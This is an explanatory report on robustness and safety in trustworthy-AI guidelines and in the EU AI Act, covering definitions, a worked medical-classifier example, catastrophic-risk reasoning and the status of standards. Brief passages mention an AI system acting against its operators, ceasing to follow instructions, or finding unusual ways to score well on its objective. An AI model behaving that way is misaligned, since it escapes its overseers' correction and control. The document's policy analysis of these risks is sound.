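# Robustness and safety as requirements of trustworthy AI: technical, social and catastrophic risk

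## What robustness and safety mean for an AI system

Guidelines for trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI) require AI systems to be robust and safe. Roughly, a robust system keeps working when conditions change, and a safe system does not cause unacceptable harm. These guidelines, which usually have no legal force, list requirements that an AI system and the people responsible for it should meet before others rely on it. The requirements typically also include privacy, fairness and human oversight. AI that meets them is called "trustworthy AI".

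*Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers, governments and private organisations have all written lists of requirements for trustworthy AI, and that these lists differ more in wording than in their underlying principles. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework for companies in 2023. The best-known list comes from the European Union.

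### The Expert Group and its three components

In June 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, set up a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (the Expert Group). Denmark, Finland, Singapore and others had already begun writing their own principles, and the Commission wanted one framework for a single European market. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, by the group's coordinator, Smuha (2019), describes 52 members from 28 countries, including philosophers, lawyers, engineers, trade unionists, consumer advocates and company representatives. The European Commission (2022) told a member of the European Parliament that, of the 50 members at the end, 23 came from industry, 17 from academia and 10 from civil society and public bodies. One member, Jaan Tallinn, had co-founded CSER, a Cambridge research centre on risks to human survival.

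The group worked by consensus and had nine months. It published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI on 8 April 2019. The guidelines are general on robustness, probably because so many different interests had to accept the text so quickly.

Under the final guidelines, trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust. The draft had only two components, one combining fundamental rights, regulation and ethical principles, and the other covering technical robustness. The group split the first component after commenters objected that it blurred legal duties with moral ones. In Smuha's account, the guidelines include robustness because AI systems can cause harm even when everyone involved means well. The guidelines then derive seven requirements that are more concrete, and the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines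 for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists "technical robustness and safety" second. The Commission says these requirements guided its later legislation on AI.

### Robustness as a relation with four parts

In everyday speech robustness belongs to a single thing. A coffee machine is robust if it generally works. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that this usage leaves too much open to be of use for machine learning, where a system learns its behaviour from data. They replace it with a relation that has four parts:

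- the target, which is what must stay stable, such as the share of sick patients a system detects;
- the modifier, which is what changes, such as the machine that takes the images;
- the domain, which is the range of changes under consideration;
- the tolerance, which is how much loss is acceptable.

Where the target is performance, the definition comes down to one inequality:

Perf(changed conditions) ≥ Perf(normal conditions) − tolerance

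The inequality has to hold for every changed condition in the domain, not just on average. Freiesleben and Grote's own formula is slightly stricter. It limits how far the target may move in either direction, so a large improvement would also count as instability. The one-sided version is enough for a hospital, where only losses matter. In both versions, robustness is a claim about what would happen if someone changed the modifier. The claim can be true without anyone making every change, but someone has to make many of them to have grounds for believing it.

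As an example with invented numbers, suppose a hospital uses a classifier to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. The classifier's sensitivity, the share of pneumonia patients it flags, is 94% on the hospital's own scanner and 88% on a second scanner across town. The hospital will accept a loss of 3 percentage points, so 88% is below its minimum of 91%. Per thousand pneumonia patients, the classifier misses 60 on the first scanner and 120 on the second.

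The conclusion that the classifier is not robust applies to one particular question. Changing any one of that question's four parts can reverse the conclusion, as the further invented figures below show.

| Part changed | Normal → changed | Test | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: sensitivity, second scanner, 3 points | 94 → 88 | 88 ≥ 91 | No |
| Target: specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears | 90 → 89 | 89 ≥ 87 | Yes |
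| Modifier: patients over 70 instead of a new scanner | 94 → 92 | 92 ≥ 91 | Yes |
| Domain: only scanners of the same make as the hospital's own | 94 → 93 at worst | 93 ≥ 91 | Yes |
| Tolerance: 7 points | 94 → 88 | 88 ≥ 87 | Yes |

The classifier is the same in every row. Nobody can say whether it is robust until all four parts are specified, and a vendor who can choose them after seeing the results can nearly always find a row where the answer is "Yes".

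Who should set a system's robustness requirements, and how, depends on its use. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), a study of robustness under the EU's AI Act, distinguishes robustness "of what" from robustness "to what" and shows how much depends on the first. A filter that selects videos for children should rarely let a harmful one through, even if it blocks many harmless ones. A shop that wants to catch most shoplifters may accept false alarms. A test that measured the wrong kind of error would certify either system for a property its users do not need. Freiesleben and Grote would also set a much lower tolerance for a clinical system than for a program that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

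The domain is the hardest part to specify. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that every learned model's performance drops under some conditions, so no system can be robust over an unlimited domain. Yet according to Tamponi and colleagues, an international technical report on neural networks describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances.

Even a demand that looks far more modest can be impossible to meet. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, considers the requirement that a classifier never change its answer when an input changes by less than some small fixed amount. To apply his argument to the X-ray case, suppose we gradually turn an image that the classifier labels "pneumonia" into one that it labels "healthy", in steps smaller than the fixed amount and passing only through realistic images. The requirement means that each image must have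 the same label as the one before it, so the last must be labelled "pneumonia". But the classifier labels it "healthy". Only a classifier that gives every image the same answer can meet the requirement, and such a classifier is useless.

The argument assumes that a path of realistic images exists. Hornischer's main theorem drops that assumption and reaches a similar result from four general principles about robust and trustworthy behaviour. He considers two ways to avoid this result. He finds letting the permitted change vary from input to input too weak, and thinks making robustness probabilistic is more promising. The four-part definition is partly protected when the target is a performance figure such as sensitivity, because a tolerance of 3 points allows a few answers to flip near the border between sick and healthy.

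### Accuracy, reliability, security, resilience and safety

Several neighbouring words often stand in for robustness, and a system can have one of these properties without the others.

Accuracy measures how close a system's outputs are to the truth, while robustness measures how steady its performance stays when conditions change. A classifier that detects 70% of pneumonia cases on every scanner in the country passes a robustness test with a tolerance of zero. A classifier that detects 94% of cases in one hospital and 88% in another fails the test even with a tolerance of 3 percentage points, although it is the better detector in both hospitals. Freiesleben and Grote therefore hold that a robustness analysis is worth doing only once a model performs well on new data of the kind it was trained on.

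In engineering, reliability means working as required for a stated time under stated conditions. If the classifier finds 94% of cases on the home scanner month after month, it is reliable there, but that doesn't show it will be reliable on the scanner across town. Not everyone uses the word this way. In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, the philosophers Grote, Genin and Sullivan treat the failure of models in real settings, despite impressive accuracy in training, as a problem of reliability, while others treat it as a problem of robustness.

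Security concerns unauthorised access. Metaverse Law's *Creating trustworthy AI and reducing liability with NIST’s AI Risk Management Framework* summarises NIST's definition as covering the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system. A thief who copies patients' X-rays from the hospital's server has breached its security without changing the classifier's sensitivity. An intruder who alters the images so that the classifier errs has exposed a weakness in both security and robustness. Resilience is mostly about how a system recovers after something goes wrong. If a power cut takes the classifier offline and it is back at 94% within the hour, it was resilient, even though its service was not stable during the outage.

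Safety differs from all of these because it concerns harm and not performance. In NIST's definition a safe system does not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. Suppose the classifier improves until it detects 94% of cases on every scanner anyone can find. The hospital, impressed, stops having radiologists check the images and sends home everyone the classifier clears. Sixty of every thousand pneumonia patients now leave untreated, at every site, with perfect consistency. The classifier is robust and its use is unsafe. (A system can also hold steady in pursuit of a goal that was wrong from the start.)

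Conversely, a classifier can lack robustness to a change of scanner without harming patients. Suppose its sensitivity falls to 50% on the second scanner, but the software recognises the unfamiliar machine and passes every such image to a radiologist, who reads it as carefully as before. The system as a whole, including the radiologist, is robust, but this claim changes one of the four parts, the target, from the classifier's detection rate to the hospital's. The European guidelines favour this wider view and apply the word "trustworthy" to the software together with the people and organisations around it.

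Official definitions sometimes combine robustness and safety. NIST defines robustness as maintaining performance "under a variety of circumstances", but adds that a robust system should limit potential harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting. The addition is sensible as policy, but it makes robustness cover two requirements that need different evidence. Evaluators need a performance figure for each set of conditions and an account of who is harmed when performance drops.

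### Risk, and the trouble with very small probabilities

No system is free of all possible harm, so safety has to mean that the remaining risk is acceptable. The EU's 2024 AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. It does not specify how to combine them, but the usual way is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm.

Multiplying the probability of a harm by its size works well enough for ordinary product faults. A hypothetical fault with a 1% chance each year of injuring ten people has an expected harm of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 injuries a year, which an engineer can compare with other faults and with the cost of a repair. An event with a one-in-a-billion chance each year of killing all eight billion people alive has an expected harm of eight deaths a year, eighty times the first figure even if a death counts as no worse than an injury. By this measure,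 the second risk deserves far more attention than the first, though it will almost certainly never happen.

That conclusion depends on the chance being one in a billion, and nobody knows that it is. If the chance is a thousand times smaller, the expected harm falls to 0.008 deaths a year and the ordinary fault matters more. If it is a thousand times larger, the expected harm rises to 8,000 deaths a year. We cannot establish that chance by testing. If a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, a bound found by solving (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 for the failure rate *p*. Supporting a rate of one in a billion would therefore take about three billion trials without a failure, under the right conditions. No such series of trials exists for a global catastrophe, and the first failure would make further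 trials impossible.

Multiplying probability by severity also treats one disaster that kills everyone as equal to the same number of deaths spread over many centuries. The calculation leaves out survivors' ability to learn from each accident and fix its cause, which is lost if everyone dies at once.

Freiesleben and Grote contrast robustness with uncertainty quantification, which estimates how far a result might be off. An uncertainty estimate weights each scenario by its likelihood, so it can look reassuring even when the worst case would be devastating, provided that case is improbable enough. Robustness ignores these probabilities and treats every scenario in the domain equally, so a single failure beyond the tolerance is enough to rule it out. They add that probabilities for different conditions of use are often unavailable or do not even make sense.

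But likelihood matters again when someone has to decide which scenarios the domain includes. A system that fails in one far-fetched catastrophe is not robust if the domain includes that scenario, however unlikely it is. If the domain excludes it, the same system passes, and the test result does not reflect the scenario at all. Freiesleben and Grote leave the choice of domain to the user and the context. People can make that choice with some confidence for scanners in two hospitals, but they have much less evidence to guide them for events that have never happened.

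## How guidelines word the requirement

In its December 2018 draft, the Expert Group asked for AI systems that were "technically robust and reliable". In its final text of April 2019, it asked for robustness from both a technical and a social perspective, and combined robustness and safety, which had been separate in the draft, into a single requirement. Other organisations worded the requirement differently. These differences affect which failures count against a system and who is responsible for them.

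### The 2018 draft

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) list ten requirements alphabetically, with robustness eighth and safety ninth. The group chose this order to stress that all ten matter equally.

The draft's "Robustness" entry requires algorithms to be secure and reliable, and to cope with errors or inconsistencies at every stage from design to use. Its four headings are reliability and reproducibility, accuracy, resilience to attack, and a fallback plan. The "Safety" entry has four sentences and no headings. It defines a safe system as one that does what it is supposed to do without harming users, resources or the environment. This definition makes correct performance part of safety, and leaves it unclear whether a system that often fails but never hurts anyone counts as unsafe.

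The safety entry is also narrower than the ethical principle behind it. The draft's "do no harm" principle covers physical, psychological, financial and social harm, and extends to animals. For people, the safety entry mentions only harm to their "physical integrity". A bank whose program wrongly refused loans would violate the principle but could argue that the safety requirement did not apply.

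Much of what an engineer would call safety work appears in the draft under headings other than "Robustness" and "Safety". The chapter on methods warns that traditional testing is not enough for systems whose behaviour varies from run to run, and recommends adversarial tests and rewards for people who find faults. It also asks for a fail-safe shutdown and a way to resume operation afterwards. The requirement on human oversight adds that a system with more autonomy needs more extensive testing.

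### One requirement instead of two

The final guidelines cut the group's ten requirements to seven, mostly by pairing them. Human oversight joined respect for human autonomy, data governance joined privacy, design for all joined non-discrimination, and robustness joined safety. Transparency and accountability stayed separate, and the group added a requirement on societal and environmental well-being. Since the group paired eight of the ten, it probably merged robustness and safety more to tidy the list than because of a considered view about safety.

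In a response to the public consultation, Avin and Belfield of CSER argued that robustness and safety "work best as stand-alone requirements", because sets of AI principles often list them individually and each has its own extensive field of study. They compared an AI system to a bridge, which nobody would call trustworthy unless it was reliable and resilient to attack, and also safe for its users and the environment. The Expert Group kept the pair separate from the other requirements but combined the two into one. Avin and Belfield may have cared more about keeping the pair separate from the other requirements, because their submission stresses how much the two differ from everything else on the list.

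Robustness and safety need different evidence, so under a joint heading a company can report accuracy figures and the results of simulated attacks without ever explaining who gets hurt when the system is wrong. But some measures belong to both. The draft treated handing over to a human operator as part of robustness, although a handover is usually meant to prevent harm, and the merger put that measure beside the text on safety. The loss seems modest because most of the draft's safety entry survived, but safety no longer has its own heading, under which its absence would be obvious.

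### The social perspective

The draft's second component was purely technical. Smuha reports that the final guidelines call for robustness "both from a technical and social perspective". They explain the social part only briefly, as due consideration of the context and environment in which a system operates. On its page for the guidelines, the European Commission instead writes that AI should be robust from a technical perspective "while taking into account its social environment".

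These two wordings could lead to different judgements of the hospital that stopped having radiologists check its X-ray classifier's work. The hospital has a robustness problem if robustness has a social side of its own, but the classifier may still pass if engineers only have to take the social environment into account. The heading "technical robustness and safety" fits the Commission's version better, and none of the seven requirements has social robustness in its name.

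The change may be partly due to criticism of the word "trustworthy". Smuha recounts that some critics of the draft thought trust could exist only between people, so calling a machine trustworthy would be meaningless. The group responded by applying the word to the people and organisations around the software as well, and after that it would have been hard to limit robustness to the software alone.

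### The four parts of the merged requirement

The final version of the requirement begins with a general demand that developers take a preventative approach to risk, so that systems reliably behave as intended, and that they protect people's mental and physical integrity. The four parts that follow each differ significantly from the draft.

The part on resilience to attack and security distinguishes attacks on the data, on the model, and on the underlying hardware and software. In the hospital, an attacker might slip mislabelled images into the training data, steal the model, or break into the server. The group also asks developers to consider "dual-use" applications and abuse by malicious actors. Such misuse differs from the other attacks because the person responsible wants the system to work. If someone uses a drug-discovery program to design a poison, the program is as accurate as before,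 so testing whether its performance holds steady would not reveal the misuse.

The final section, "Fallback plan and general safety", includes most of the draft's safety entry. When something goes wrong, a system might switch from a statistical method to fixed rules, or ask a human operator before it continues. The draft protected "users", but the final text protects living beings, so a self-driving car must also be safe for pedestrians. The group dropped a sentence that would be useful today, on the need for formal mechanisms to measure and guide a system's adaptability. In *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), the group put fallback plans with reliability and gave general safety its own heading.

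Accuracy means the ability to make correct judgements, predictions, recommendations or decisions. The draft mistakenly defined it partly by the AI's "confidence", although a system can be confident and wrong. The final version drops the word. It says that a system should indicate how likely errors are when some are unavoidable, and that accuracy should be especially high where a system directly affects human lives, but it gives no figures.

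The last part, on reliability and reproducibility, comes closest to a definition of robustness. A reliable system works properly across a range of inputs and situations, while a reproducible one behaves the same way when someone repeats an experiment under the same conditions. The draft had used "reproducibility" to mean consistency across different situations and input data, which is nearly the opposite because the conditions change. The final text correctly separates the two ideas, although many engineers would use "robustness" for what it calls reliability.

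Freiesleben and Grote define robustness by a target, a modifier, a domain and a tolerance, and the guidelines leave much of this open. They name several modifiers, such as new surroundings and hostile agents. They leave the domain vague, as "a range of situations" could mean two hospitals or every hospital in Europe, and they set no tolerance. There is a good reason for this. The draft itself observed that a system recommending songs does not raise the same sensitivities as one recommending a critical medical treatment, and no single figure would suit both. But the open wording lets developers claim that almost any working system complies.

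### Three clauses with a wide reach

Vague wording can also make a requirement broader than intended. Three clauses in the final text could apply to far more than faulty products.

Under the guidelines, developers should minimise harm that is unintentional or unexpected, but prevent "unacceptable harm". Minimising harm leaves much more room for compromise than preventing it. For example, a hospital trying to minimise harm can tolerate a classifier that misses some pneumonia cases if its doctors would miss more without it. The guidelines do not define "unacceptable" or set a probability below which a harm ceases to count, so on any ordinary reading the clause covers a small chance of killing thousands of people.

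Testing cannot rule out a very rare disaster, so a developer may be unsure whether they have prevented unacceptable harm. The section on trade-offs comes closest to addressing this case. The group added it because commenters wanted guidance on conflicts between requirements. According to Smuha, it provides that where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, development and use "should not proceed in that form". Together with the requirement to prevent unacceptable harm, this amounts to a rule for stopping a project. Its weakness is that the developer decides both which harms are unacceptable and whether the trade-off is ethical.

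A second clause extends the requirement to other agents "(human and artificial)" that may interact with a system adversarially. In 2019 an artificial adversary was most likely a bot or a program built to fool a classifier, but the same words also cover an AI agent that can plan, write code and look for weaknesses on its own. The clause protects a system from others and does not cover a system that itself acts against its operators or third parties. Misalignment falls under the requirement only through the more general demand that systems behave as intended. That demand fits the problem well, at least where developers and users intend the same thing.

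The most promising clause bases the level of safety measures on the size of the risk, which in turn depends on the system's capabilities. Where developers can foresee particularly high risks from a system or its development, they should develop and test safety measures proactively. The draft had no equivalent clause. It tied the amount of testing to a system's autonomy and otherwise stressed the context of use.

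Capability is an incomplete guide to risk, because an image classifier that is harmless for sorting holiday photographs is dangerous for sorting patients. It becomes a better guide as systems become more general. A model that can find security holes in any software poses much the same danger whether its owner sells it as a programming assistant or an office tool, but a rule based on intended use would treat the two products differently. The reference to the development process also matters, because it makes the requirement apply before release. The members could not agree on how to describe longer-term concerns about much more capable AI, yet they adopted a text that calls for stronger safety measures as capability increases. They did not say how to measure capability or at what level stronger measures should begin.

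### How other organisations word it

Five other texts cover similar topics. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly high-income countries, adopted AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. ISO/IEC 22989 is a vocabulary of AI terms from the two main international standards bodies. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. Article 12 deals with reliability.

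| Text | What must hold | Under which conditions | Override or shutdown | Who is responsible | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European guidelines (2019) | Intended behaviour; minimal unintended harm; no unacceptable harm | Changed surroundings; hostile people or programs | Fallback plan; override comes under human oversight | Those who develop, deploy or use AI, except consumers | No |
| OECD Principle 1.4 (2024) | Appropriate functioning; no unreasonable safety or security risk | Normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, other adverse conditions | Yes, "as appropriate" | Everyone with an active role in the system's life cycle | No |
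| NIST framework (2023) | Steady performance; no danger to life, health, property or the environment | "A variety of circumstances" for performance; "defined conditions" for safety | Yes, as a recommended practice | Organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI | No |
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | No unwanted harm; no vulnerability to attack | The whole life cycle | Not in the safety principle; people keep the final say over life and death | Governments, developers and users | No |
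| ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) | The system's level of performance | "Any circumstances" | No | Nobody, as it is only a definition | Only through a contract or law that adopts it |
| Council of Europe convention, Article 12 (2024) | Reliability and trust in outputs | The whole life cycle | No | States that ratify it | Yes, for those states once it is in force |

The OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* gives the most useful list of conditions, requiring a system to function appropriately in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and "other adverse conditions". A manufacturer therefore cannot excuse a failure by showing that the customer ignored the manual if it could have expected customers to do so. The standard of "unreasonable" risk is probably easier to apply than "unacceptable harm", because the risk can be weighed against the cost of further precautions. It may also be weaker,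 since a developer could call a grave risk reasonable if the benefits were large enough.

The two standards definitions differ very little in wording. NIST took the phrase "a variety of circumstances" from one ISO/IEC document, and nearly every system meets that standard if two situations count as a variety. ISO/IEC 22989 has "any circumstances", which no learned system can meet. UNESCO's safety principle also asks for the impossible, because it calls for people to prevent and eliminate unwanted harms, and nobody can eliminate all of them from a system in use.

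The OECD's 2024 revision of its principle goes further than the 2019 version on the power to stop a system. It asks for mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk causing undue harm or "exhibit undesired behaviour". The second ground is broader, because operators need not show that any harm is likely. The OECD mentioned bias, disinformation and distorted markets when it announced the revision, but the wording would also apply to a much more dangerous system that had stopped following instructions. According to the background to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, the aim was to make override possible "by human interaction". However, the principle does not specify who or what must do the overriding, so an automatic cut-off might satisfy it.

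The same revision also widened what the heading covers. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation, counts three new provisions in the 2024 update, two of them in Principle 1.4. One is the override clause, and the other recommends mechanisms to bolster information integrity while respecting freedom of expression. That is reasonable to want from AI developers, but it has little to do with robustness, since a chatbot can work flawlessly under all conditions and still produce convincing falsehoods for anyone who asks.

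NIST comes closest to the arrangement that Avin and Belfield recommended. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) lists NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. "Safe" is its own characteristic, separate from "secure and resilient" and from "valid and reliable", which includes robustness. A company that works through the framework therefore has to consider harm under its own heading. NIST also recommends that operators be able to shut down or modify a system that departs from its expected behaviour. In a passage on setting priorities, it says that development and deployment should cease safely where "catastrophic risks are present", until people can manage the risks sufficiently. The European guidelines reach a similar result only if a reader combines the clause on unacceptable harm with the section on trade-offs.

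That wording could change. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. None of these subjects is central to robustness or safety, but NIST could also change other passages during the revision. In mid-2026, Dhiman described the revision as still under way.

Nearly all of these texts are vague about who is responsible. The European guidelines address "AI practitioners", which covers both the company that built the X-ray classifier and the hospital that bought it. If the classifier fails on a new scanner, the company can say the hospital should have tested it there, and the hospital can say the company should have warned it. The guidelines do not settle which of them is responsible, and neither does the OECD's term "AI actors".

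The Council of Europe's convention is the only one of the six written as binding law, and its requirement is the mildest. States were willing to accept much stronger language about safety in documents that do not bind them. Article 12 obliges each state to take measures, "as appropriate", to promote the reliability of AI systems and trust in their outputs. These measures "could include" requirements on quality and security. A government might well comply by funding a testing laboratory, even if hospitals in its territory kept using untested classifiers. The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and it exempts national defence.

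## How the requirement becomes law, standards and checklists

The European guidelines are not legally binding. The Expert Group turned its seven requirements into a practical checklist, and the EU's legislators later wrote several of these requirements into the AI Act of 2024. European standards bodies are now converting the Act's articles into technical specifications. The wording gets more detailed at each stage, but no text in force yet sets a threshold that a system must meet to count as robust.

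### The assessment list

The guidelines of April 2019 ended with a pilot checklist, which organisations tried out over the rest of that year. Under robustness and safety, it asked developers whether they had:

- verified how the system behaves in unexpected situations and environments;
- considered whether the system could be "dual-use" and, if so, taken precautions such as not releasing it;
- provided a sufficient fallback plan for attacks and other surprises;
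- worked out what harm an inaccurate prediction would cause.

In July 2020 the group replaced the pilot with the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), whose questions are more technical. Developers state whether they hired or assigned people to attack the system, whether a duplicate system can take over after a fault, and whether they have a procedure for handling low-confidence results. If the system keeps learning in use, they also state whether they considered what could go wrong if it found unusual ways to score well on its objective. This last question comes closer to addressing misalignment than anything in the guidelines' text on robustness.

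A "yes" is weak evidence that a system is robust or safe, because most of the questions are about whether an activity took place and few are about its result. For example, the company behind the X-ray classifier could truthfully answer that it tested the system in unexpected environments even if it tried a single unfamiliar scanner, saw sensitivity fall from 94% to 88%, and sold the product anyway. No outsider checks the answers. A system also can't be scored by counting the yeses, because a "yes" to some questions, such as whether low accuracy could have damaging consequences, is a sign of risk.

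A "no" on a checklist is more informative than a "yes". A team that has never thought about a fallback plan will find that out in an afternoon. A buyer or a court can also later hold the company to its written answers.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act places its full product requirements on high-risk AI systems. A system can fall into this category in two ways. Annex I lists existing EU product laws, including the one on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the law in question requires an outside body to assess it. Annex III lists sensitive uses, among them hiring, marking exams and deciding who gets credit. (The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models.)

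Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, while the Act deals with harm mainly in Article 9, on risk management. The Act therefore separates robustness from safety again, five years after the Expert Group merged them. A company that puts a system on the market under its own name, which the Act calls a "provider", can be fined up to €15 million for breaching these articles. For a large company, the limit is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

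Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's life. Consistency is a separate duty, so a classifier whose sensitivity falls from 94% to 88% as hospitals replace their scanners could breach it, even if 88% would have been appropriate when it was sold.

Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring these levels, so the legislators knew that there was not yet an agreed way to measure them.

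Paragraph 3 requires the instructions for use to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics behind the figure. Article 13 extends this to robustness and cybersecurity, and to known circumstances that could affect any of the three, so a hospital should be able to learn from the instructions that the classifier does worse on certain scanners. Because these are disclosure duties, a provider that honestly declares a poor figure satisfies paragraph 3, though it may still fail paragraph 1.

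Paragraph 4 sets out the core robustness requirement, that systems be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, in particular those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. On its face, this is stricter than "appropriate", since a provider can often do more than a use strictly needs. The next sentence allows providers to achieve robustness through redundancy, which "may include" backup or fail-safe plans. This is weaker than the guidelines, in which the Expert Group wanted AI systems generally to have safeguards that enable a fallback plan.

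The same paragraph requires providers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after sale. If the hospital's classifier wrongly clears a pneumonia patient, the records may list that patient as healthy. A classifier that retrains on those records learns to label similar images as healthy, and repeats the mistake with more confidence.

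Paragraph 5 concerns "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's weaknesses to change its use, outputs or performance. Providers need measures, "where appropriate", against the poisoning of training data, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. Measuring resistance to these is a technical field of its own. A radiologist who misuses the classifier with a valid password is not an unauthorised third party, so the provider has to consider that case under Article 9, which covers foreseeable misuse.

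None of the five paragraphs of Article 15 contains a number. But Article 9 requires providers to test their systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they defined beforehand, a rule that commentators on Article 15 tend to overlook. This stops a provider from choosing the target and the tolerance after seeing the results, though the provider can still choose a lenient threshold in advance.

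### What a harmonised standard does

A provider may argue from first principles that its system is appropriately robust, but the usual and easier route in EU product law is to follow a harmonised standard. The Commission asks the European standards bodies for a technical standard, checks the result against the law, and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A product that conforms to the standard then benefits from a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements that the standard covers. The European Commission explains that this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. If a system conforms to a standard covering Article 15, an authority that doubts its compliance has to show that it does not comply, rather than the provider having to show that it does.

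A company can ignore the standard and prove compliance another way. The presumption of compliance covers only the requirements that the standard covers, so each standard has an annex matching its clauses to the Act's requirements. But this presumption makes a weak standard harmful, because it would protect weak products from challenge.

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the AI standards, which their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts. The request covers ten areas, with separate entries for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the drafters missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

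CEN and CENELEC then shortened their procedure. Normally, national members and others comment on a draft during an "enquiry", and a formal vote follows later. Under the exceptional measure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the bodies can publish a draft after a positive enquiry, without a formal vote, and leave any comments for the next version. They could therefore publish a draft unchanged even if hospitals objected that it allowed too large a drop in performance.

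### Where the standards stand

Only one standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has completed the whole process. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert gives 14 October 2026 as the date it applies as a harmonised standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard explains how a provider in any sector can define, implement and maintain a quality management system. Article 17 of the Act requires such a system. A manufacturer that follows EN 18286 is presumed to have internal procedures that comply, but the presumption does not cover whether its classifier works on a second scanner.

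Two relevant European standards are still drafts, as the prefix "prEN" indicates. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft prEN 18228, went to national members for enquiry in May 2026. DIN, the German standards body, lists a June 2026 edition of the cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, in its project entry *Artificial intelligence*. According to its scope, reproduced in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, the cybersecurity standard will cover nearly the same attacks as paragraph 5 of Article 15 and provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a given measure is good enough. If the final text includes such criteria, cybersecurity may be the first part of Article 15 with a usable test of success.

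The robustness standard is furthest behind. Accuracy and robustness used to share the draft prEN 18229-2, whose comment period closed on 6 January 2026, according to Serbia's standards institute, ISS. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from the Luxembourg authorities' Portail Qualité, shows that the committee has since given that number to a draft on transparency. Accuracy is now prEN 18229-4 and robustness is prEN 18229-5. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives a starting date of 4 August 2026 for the robustness part and lists no draft.

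Some official pages are out of date. DIN still lists prEN 18229-2 under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", above a summary of the transparency draft. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has a non-binding robustness guide for providers to use until the standards arrive, and it also refers them to prEN 18229-2, which now covers transparency.

These committees may end up deciding what "appropriate" means, so their working methods have drawn scrutiny. A complainant wanted the committees to publish their minutes and working documents, and the interests of society at large to be better represented. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry and on 27 November 2026 asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Tamponi and colleagues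 note that copyright also keeps the finished standards from being freely available, so researchers often work with other definitions of robustness.

### When the obligations apply

No company has to comply with Article 15 yet. Under the original Act, the high-risk rules would have applied from 2 August 2026 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 to the products in Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first of the original dates. Its preamble gives the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

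The new compliance dates are fixed and will apply even if the robustness standard isn't ready. The old joint draft took 32 months to go from the Commission's request to the end of its comment period. The separate robustness project began 16 months before the first group of systems must comply. It can presumably reuse much of the earlier text, but there is little time for another restart.

Two other changes affect who has to meet Article 15. Machinery leaves the full high-risk regime, but the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, according to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. For other products in Annex I, the Commission may limit particular requirements of the AI Act where product law already protects people equally well. A transitional rule in the Act also exempts systems already on the market when the obligations begin,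 unless their design later changes significantly. Hospitals could therefore keep using an older classifier that nobody has assessed under Article 15.

### Are general rules enough?

Tamponi and colleagues argued in November 2025 that Article 15 sets objectives without parameters, metrics or acceptability thresholds, and that the planned standards are too general to supply them. In their view, what must stay stable (robustness "of what") and what the system must withstand (robustness "to what") both depend on the use, the data and the type of model. For example, images can be blurred or noisy, while text can contain typing errors or changes of style. Some training techniques that improve accuracy also make certain models easier to fool.

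They illustrate this with two published studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images:

| | Kidney cancer | Tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Stained tissue samples | Chest X-rays |
| Training data | The Cancer Genome Atlas | A hospital in Shenzhen, China |
| Test data | University of Aachen, Germany | The same hospital, and a US collection |
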